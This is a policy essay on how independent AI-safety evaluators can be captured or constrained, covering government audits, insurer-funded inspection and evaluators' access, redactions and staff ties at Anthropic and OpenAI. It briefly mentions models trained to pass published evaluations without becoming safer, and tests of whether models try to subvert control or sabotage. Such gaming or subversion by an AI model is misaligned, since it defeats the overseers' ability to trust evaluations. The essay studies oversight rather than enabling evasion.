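Giving a government more power over AI audits creates the opposite danger, that officials will use an audit to punish a company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows why developers might worry. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

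The judges disagreed. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Other parts of the government seemed less worried. Transformer noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newest model despite the designation.

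This was a dispute about contract terms, and the government's case did not rest on a failed safety test. But an audit would be very useful to an official who wanted to pressure a developer. Experts disagree about how to measure the gravest risks, so an unfavourable finding would be hard to disprove, especially if it relied on secret evidence. An official could also do a lot of damage without falsifying anything, by ordering extra tests for one company but not its competitors. CAISI is poorly placed to resist such requests while its staff report to the White House and its results stay unpublished.

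The same weakness could help a developer that the government likes. A White House that can ask for a harsh report can also ask for a gentle one, which outsiders would find much harder to notice.

### Safeguards that have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports a second inspection by a body with different loyalties. The repeat measurements in Gujarat and the alternating bank examiners both exposed leniency that nobody could have proved from a single set of reports. The second inspector should work alongside the first, because having examiners take turns weakened supervision of the banks. The British and American institutes answer to different governments, so they are well placed to check each other. They have tested some models jointly, which saves effort but prevents comparison of two independent results.

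Expert staff also help agencies resist capture. Poorly resourced state agencies were more lenient with banks, and the FAA could not properly oversee work it no longer had the people to check. In case studies that Moss and Carpenter review, three American health agencies with strong scientific staffs kept more distance from the industries they regulated than the agency that oversees gun dealers did. An AI institute needs to pay well enough to keep expert staff, because otherwise the people it trains will leave to work for the developers.

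Some evidence suggests that publicity helps against capture. A study in Moss and Carpenter's book found that mine-safety inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised accidents. The drawback is that this attention comes only after an accident. A legal duty to publish every evaluation by a fixed date, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would bring some of it earlier. The duty would also make it obvious when a body like CAISI had stopped publishing.

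The evidence for long bans on joining the industry is weaker, because studies of bank supervisors and patent examiners conflict. A three-year ban could also deter many of the best candidates for government jobs in AI, who would expect to return to a developer. A shorter ban that covered only the companies an evaluator had personally tested would deter fewer of them. Beim's advice to reward supervisors for disagreeing with their colleagues has hardly been tested but would cost little to try.

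Courts protect companies better than they protect the public. A developer that gets an unfair report can sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's decision, and a judge can make the government explain itself. If the report is too favorable, the people at risk usually don't know it and often have no right to sue. An inspector who wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to favor the company. A law could partly correct this by letting an independent official, such as a parliamentary auditor, see the full evidence and order a repeat of any evaluation that looked too favorable.

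## Insurers as paymasters of safety inspection

An insurer that covers a factory has promised to pay for the damage if the factory explodes, whereas a government inspector who passed it as safe rarely loses money. If the insurer also employs the safety inspector, a lenient inspection can cost the insurer money, so it has more reason to want an accurate one than a factory hiring its own auditor does.

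In the incentive inequality, an ordinary auditor who slants a report loses only if somebody finds out (q × L). An insurer whose inspector passes a cracked boiler has to pay the claim if the boiler explodes, even if nobody blames the inspection. The insurer can still lose a customer by being strict, so p × V remains, but the expected claims give it a reason to be strict anyway. It can also lose business by exaggerating the danger, because a competitor can offer a lower premium.

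### Boilers

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, opened the company in 1866. They thought insurance would give factory owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

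The company insured a boiler only if it was in good repair. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February 1869, which lists 332 boilers examined and 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it. The company said it often found such boilers in places with compulsory annual inspections, because the law there required only a water-pressure test, which did not check for corrosion. The company had an interest in belittling public inspectors, but the hole was physical evidence of the corrosion.

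*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by Fitch from about 1916, put the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums and warned that skimping on it risked a disproportionate rise in claims. Insurers therefore had a financial reason to inspect thoroughly, whereas an auditor paid by the client has the opposite incentive. Brannigan's *Current Ratemaking Procedures in Boiler and Machinery Insurance* explains that by the 1960s, boiler insurers treated inspection costs the same way as claims when they set their rates. Their inspectors also generally held the licences needed to issue the safety certificates that most states required for certain boilers.

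It is harder to show how many explosions the insurers prevented. Britain had private boiler inspection from 1855 and boiler insurance from 1859, yet recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose from 486 in the 1850s to 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Steam power was spreading and record-keeping was improving, so the rise doesn't prove that the inspectors failed. But insurance was voluntary, so careless owners could go without it. Insurers also had their own reasons to keep the state out. In 1869 one insurer's manager proposed having expert witnesses at inquests into boiler deaths, partly to discourage government intervention.

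### Electrical goods and cars

Fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which began in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electricity was new, and the insurers paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Today manufacturers pay UL to test their products, a client-pays arrangement. LawAI argues that this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they demand a reliable safety mark. This argument is only partly convincing, since a fire can spread to the neighbours and few shoppers know how strict a laboratory is.

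The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit founded in 1959, still depends on car insurers for funding. It crash-tests cars, which it usually buys from dealers, and publishes the results. The insurers have good reason to pay for the tests together, because a safer car reduces claims for whichever of them covers it.

In 2012 the IIHS introduced a crash test that imitates clipping a tree or pole. A quarter of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many cars had done well in older tests because their strongest crash structures were near the middle, but the barrier in the new test missed those structures. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only two earned the top rating of "good", one was "acceptable", and eight were "marginal" or "poor".

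Manufacturers responded quickly. By the IIHS's count, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and almost three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. But some had strengthened only the driver side, which was the side the IIHS tested. When it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating. The IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a published evaluation without making it much safer, so an insurer's evaluators would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

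The insurers' financial interest only partly explains this success. Many American states let drivers carry as little as $25,000 of cover for injuring one person, so an insurer can pay far less for a death than the family loses. The 2012 test also measured protection for people inside the car, which buyers care about, so a poor rating could hurt sales. A developer's customers have less reason to care about a cyberattack on somebody else. The IIHS's ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, which LawAI cites, are a closer parallel.

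### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

A LawAI plan set out by the law professor Gabriel Weil would replace verifiers chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance. The government would decide how much cover each developer needed and check that insurers could pay. The insurers would judge the developer's safety, using their own specialists or outside evaluators. An evaluator would then work for an insurer, which would lose money if the assessment was wrong.

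Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger another assessment. Insurers could require repairs as a condition of cover and charge more for models that were hard to evaluate. They would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. The disclosure requirement matters because insurers normally gain little by publishing what their inspectors find, and a client facing a lawsuit has good reason to want the findings kept private.

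The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is building a voluntary system for AI agents that combines a safety standard, audits against that standard and insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article by people at the company, explains that small AI vendors already buy insurance to win large customers and must adopt the safeguards their insurers require. It also says that nobody yet has good enough risk models for frontier systems.

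AIUC has some of the same conflicts as certifiers that depend on fees, because it gains when more companies meet its standard. Insurance claims would discourage it from setting a lenient standard only if AIUC, or an insurer with real control over the standard, bore a large share of the losses. One of its early investors is a co-founder of Anthropic, a tie that would matter if AIUC assessed Anthropic or a rival.

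### How a coverage cap changes what is worth inspecting

Every insurance policy has a limit. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at $20 billion. By LawAI's figure, COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, 800 times that limit.

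Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. The insurer can pay for one inspection to prevent an ordinary accident and another to prevent a catastrophe. Each costs $3 million a year and halves the chance of the event it targets.

| Invented example | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | $500 million | $1 trillion |
| Yearly chance without the inspection | 2% | 0.1% |
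| Yearly chance with the inspection | 1% | 0.05% |
| Expected damage prevented per year | $5 million | $500 million |
| Expected claims the insurer avoids per year | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Is the $3 million inspection worth it to the insurer? | Yes | No |

The second inspection does 100 times as much good for the public, but the insurer would lose $2.5 million a year by paying for it. The cap also removes the insurer's financial reason to make the catastrophe smaller. If better emergency planning cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the insurer would still owe $1 billion.

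Cover doesn't have to match the full damage for the insurer to pay for inspection, though. In this example, the second inspection is worth its cost to the insurer once the cap exceeds $6 billion, and at $20 billion it saves the insurer $10 million a year. If the catastrophe were ten times less likely, however, the saving at $20 billion would be only $1 million, less than the inspection costs, and the insurer would again skip it.

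LawAI accepts that in the worst disasters insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and it wants public oversight of those risks. It adds that the precautions against small and large harms overlap. This is true of guarding a model against theft or containing it during tests, but less so of checking whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, which matters mostly for losses no insurer could pay.

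Trout, who now works for AIUC but did this research without its funding, prefers a mandate aimed at catastrophes. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to want the other developers inspected strictly, much as nuclear operators do. Like a pooled assessment fund with few payers, the mutual would need outsiders on its board. The mandate would also bar developers from relying on a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive puts no outsider's money at risk.

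*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that, for losses too large for any insurer to cover, the government charge AI developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the risk as estimated by a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy. The fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk, but unlike an insurer, a respondent who underestimated the risk of a catastrophe would not lose money if it happened.

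### Harms that never become claims

A liability insurer pays only when its client is legally responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under current American law, a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that victims can prove would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, and new technologies have few well-established precautions.

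Sometimes victims won't know whom to sue. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. An insurer that expects no claim has no financial reason to check whether a model helps with such attacks.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written record could have helped someone sue. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that clearer liability is the remedy. He cites workplace accidents, for which American states made employers responsible in the 1910s. Insurers' engineers then worked on factory safety, and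 injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery and other laws may explain part of that fall. For AI, he suggests making developers pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, which would give their lawyers less to dispute.

### Little data and a pull towards light inspection

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers. Few companies had to report cyberattacks, so insurers had little idea how often they happened. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers mostly assessed clients with questionnaires and set prices by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Many kept the questionnaires because clients and brokers disliked anything more intrusive.

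This is a serious problem for LawAI's plan, because a developer would still choose its insurer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's expected claims are $80 million a year and that five insurers estimate them at $40 million, $60 million, $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The developer will probably buy from the first, which underestimates the claims most and sees the least need for inspection. That insurer will soon lose money and correct its mistake if accidents are common, but if they are rare, it could collect premiums for many years first, and the managers who set the price may have left by then.

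Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and that many now scan clients' systems continuously and require safeguards such as a second login step. Evaluators can also attack an AI model cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the rate of serious incidents far better than the government did. Crude pricing could help too, since a premium that rises with a developer's size makes expansion more expensive, but it would not reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size.

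CSIS recommends licensing independent verification organisations to give insurers reliable information. This would combine licensed verification with insurance, which LawAI treats as rival approaches. It would work best if the insurer, rather than the developer, chose the verifier.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes requests by AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general business policies. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to CSIS. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

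Riedenstein hopes insurers' retreat will push companies to adopt safety standards so they can get cover again. That could happen, but until it does, an exclusion works like a coverage cap of zero, so the insurer has no reason to inspect. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, while the problem for developers is that insurers won't sell them enough cover. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have explored captives.

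A law requiring insurance could therefore fail at the start if nobody would sell the policies. As a fallback, Trout suggests making insurers offer cover through a joint company, which would probably raise premiums and make relations with developers more hostile. Lawmakers could also begin with a modest minimum level of cover and raise it as insurers gained experience.

Some insurers are already selling cover for smaller AI risks. HSB, the old boiler insurer, launched such a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, according to the newsletter post *The coverage gap*. HSB anticipates claims over, for example, a slippery floor caused by an AI-controlled heating and cooling system, or water damage from a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance.

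## Control through access, redaction and staff ties

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models, records and employees. The developer decides who gets that access, how long it lasts and what the evaluator may publish, and it may later offer jobs to the evaluator's staff. Any of these can influence a report, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

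For an unpaid evaluator, V in the incentive inequality is mostly the value of future access. METR could replace a donor, but it can get Anthropic's internal data only from Anthropic.

### How access and time affect the findings

A short test tends to favour the developer, because evaluators need time to find out what a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous ability and each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing it. Evaluators would have a 96% chance of finding it in 30 days (1 − 0.9^30), but only a 65% chance in ten days, even if they made no mistakes.

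METR complained in April 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini was rushed. It had less time than for earlier models such as o1 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary for the system card, the developer's account of how it tested a new model, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. METR disclosed all this and called the assessment preliminary, but a reader who saw only the summary might have taken it for a full, independent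 test.

METR's later study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was much more thorough. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time over that period, or roughly 28 person-weeks.

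### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to evaluators embedded in the company. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic announced METR's access a month later. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

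OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, were more restrictive. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed but was glad OpenAI had done it at all, since nobody had forced it to. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman's pledge.

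The terms are least clear about how the access can end. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication | Redaction | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | METR publishes its results, with no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges |
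| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | After four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a handful of models | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information | After six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 |
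| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | METR publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information | After two planned assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |

An end date puts much the same pressure on an auditor as a contract up for renewal. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so it will probably finish its report just as it negotiates the larger assessment. OpenAI could remove this pressure by settling the terms of the larger assessment before it sees the first report.

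### Approval, delay and attestation

The new agreements are still much better than those OpenAI used a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to get written approval before publishing their research. The contracts also treated the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a tester needed permission even to tell readers what rules it had worked under.

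Apollo Research now has the right to explain those conditions publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Explaining them stops readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one, though it doesn't reveal the missing evidence.

Delaying publication of an assessor's findings can be reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies such a period, because publishing a flaw early could help criminals exploit it. This reason doesn't apply to a finding that managers ignored their own approval procedure. A long delay could also let a company release a model before customers learn what the assessor found. A fixed limit on delays, with extensions only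 for exploitable flaws, would keep most of the benefit.

Apollo also can't publish what it learned from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes the terms, which let Apollo tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. But if an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test, and no document recorded this, Apollo could publish the allegation only if OpenAI confirmed it.

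Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, including any parts redacted for the public. It has authority over OpenAI but is still part of OpenAI's own governance. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let government officials challenge a redaction.

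### Two versions of METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can stop its client from quietly correcting a weak argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this argument.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

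METR then published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended reading the first. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen an improved report and a milder review without learning how weak the original argument had been. Financial audits usually have the same problem, because auditors get clients to correct the accounts before publication and the public rarely sees the corrections.

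METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 also came in two versions (METR, 2026). METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Without that access, METR could have judged only the argument Anthropic chose to publish.

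### The redactions of November 2026

METR's access mattered most where Anthropic's private risk report was less certain than its public one. In the public report, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

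The factor of two mattered because it was relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published its separate study of Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the supporting numbers are public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Including other developers'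 models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, so METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's October announcement describes its redactions as narrow. For this study, which began in August, the company had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees that an outsider doesn't.

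METR still published a conclusion that made Anthropic's August report look too reassuring, which is good evidence that the company didn't control the conclusion. But Amodei had been warning publicly since September about AI speeding up AI research, so the finding also supported his argument for slowing down. Some investors may also like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A report that an executive had overruled the safety team would have been a harder test of the arrangement.

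Earlier redactions mattered much less. In METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, they covered details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. In a 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR likewise reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

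The change may result from better access. An outsider testing a finished model learns little that a competitor couldn't learn by testing it too, but an embedded evaluator needs some of a company's most valuable secrets to work out how quickly it is progressing and why.

### What readers can learn from a redaction notice

A notice that a company has cut something should make readers suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often the company also cuts harmless material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of an evaluator's important findings would embarrass the company. Under a broad right to redact, the company cuts 90% of the embarrassing findings and 60% of the others, many of which contain trade secrets. The chance that any given cut hides an embarrassment is then

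0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

so the notice has told readers very little. If a narrower right meant that the company could cut only 40% of the embarrassing findings and 10% of the others, the chance would be

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

A narrow right to redact leaves more of the evidence in the report and makes each remaining redaction look worse, which gives the company a reason to redact less. Someone other than the company has to judge whether a redaction falls within that right. METR can tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers can't check whether Anthropic had a good reason for it.

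### The three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

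The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

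The public accounts don't settle who is right, and they don't entirely contradict each other. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and the company could still enforce that rule more harshly because the employee was a critic. An outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, what OpenAI had authorised them to share with METR and how it had treated similar breaches to judge the case.

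The effect on evaluators could be the same whichever account is true. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and isn't sure what the rules allow, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. METR could therefore learn less even if it kept all its contractual rights.

A developer could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator and by letting the evaluator interview them without a manager present. It could also promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes in their answers. Legal protection would be stronger. California's 2025 AI law protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

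### Jobs, friendships and shares

Korbak and Balesni had worked for evaluators before joining OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning, lists Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Others moved from AI companies to evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became the UK institute's chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors.

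These moves help because someone who has trained frontier models knows where a company is likely to cut corners. The dismissals also show that former evaluators don't necessarily become loyal company employees. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has the same reason to be agreeable as an ambitious bank examiner, and the pay gap may well be larger.

Friendships between auditors and company staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, citing the example of an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client. He praises METR's candour but thinks its disclosure understates the problem.

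Readers learn little from organisation-wide disclosure, because the ties that matter are those of the people who worked on a particular report. METR could state in each report whether any of its authors had a close friend, partner or recent employer at the company, without naming anyone. It could have staff with the closest ties assess a different developer. It could also ask a few experts from outside this social circle, such as accident investigators or security auditors, to review the draft and challenge its assumptions.

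Shares are easier to deal with. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which is a sensible rule, especially for former employees, who often keep shares after they leave. If an evaluator on a $300,000 salary still had $3 million of shares in a former employer, a report that cut the share price by 10% would cost them a year's pay.

A ban on shareholdings doesn't cover a takeover. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The price was about four times Goodfire's valuation in its last announced funding round. At $5 billion, an employee who owned 1% of Goodfire would have received $50 million, before tax and any payments owed first to investors. Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence, but OpenAI or another developer could make a higher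 offer.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is also meant mainly to help the company's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It could still be the most useful of the four projects, but it is better treated as advice to OpenAI than as a check on the company. It would help if OpenAI's protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods covered merger talks as well as jobs and shares.

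### Whether evaluations mainly lend developers credibility

Some critics think the arrangement does more harm than good. They argue that a developer can cite its evaluators as proof that it takes safety seriously, even though no evaluator can stop a release.

The critics' deeper objection is that voluntary evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They think the developer of a technology that might cause a catastrophe should have to show that it is safe before going ahead. Under voluntary evaluation, the developer can continue unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators say their tests can't prove a model safe, so a model can pass because nobody found the problem in time. Critics add that evaluation has drawn money and talented people away from campaigning for laws that would bind the companies.

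Confidentiality makes the first charge stronger. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. The rule is understandable, since no company would open its records to people who might discuss them online. But it leaves the outsiders who know most about a developer less free than others to criticise it. If METR's staff stay silent about a misleading claim, the public can't tell whether they agree with it.

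Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and too little independence and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. To him, presenting it as one looks like an attempt to escape real oversight.

Evaluators reply that they have never claimed to provide that oversight. METR's staff have said that it issued its 2024 correction partly to avoid accidentally giving companies undeserved credibility. They also see companies' reluctance to share information as a bigger obstacle than METR's own limited capacity.

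Their other main reply is that legislators can't require a test that nobody knows how to carry out, and that voluntary work develops the methods and trains the people that a later law will need. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors with relevant expertise, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models already agree to use external evaluators in many cases. These rules count against the claim that voluntary work has left no room for legislation, though they don't prove that evaluation helped to bring them about, or that stricter ones wouldn't have come sooner without it.

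The critics are right that evaluators lack authority over developers. Anthropic did not have to change anything after METR's November findings, and a developer that expects a bad result can keep evaluators out. The critics are less convincing when they treat all evaluations as publicity. Without METR, the public would have known only Anthropic's August estimate, and not that the company's private version was less certain.

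How much undeserved credit a developer gets depends largely on what readers know about its refusals. Four large developers took part in METR's 2026 pilot, but a list of participants doesn't show who declined an invitation or which records the participants withheld. Evaluators could publish every request for access, with the company's answer and the date, as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI. A company that wanted credit for granting access would then also have to accept a public record of its refusals.
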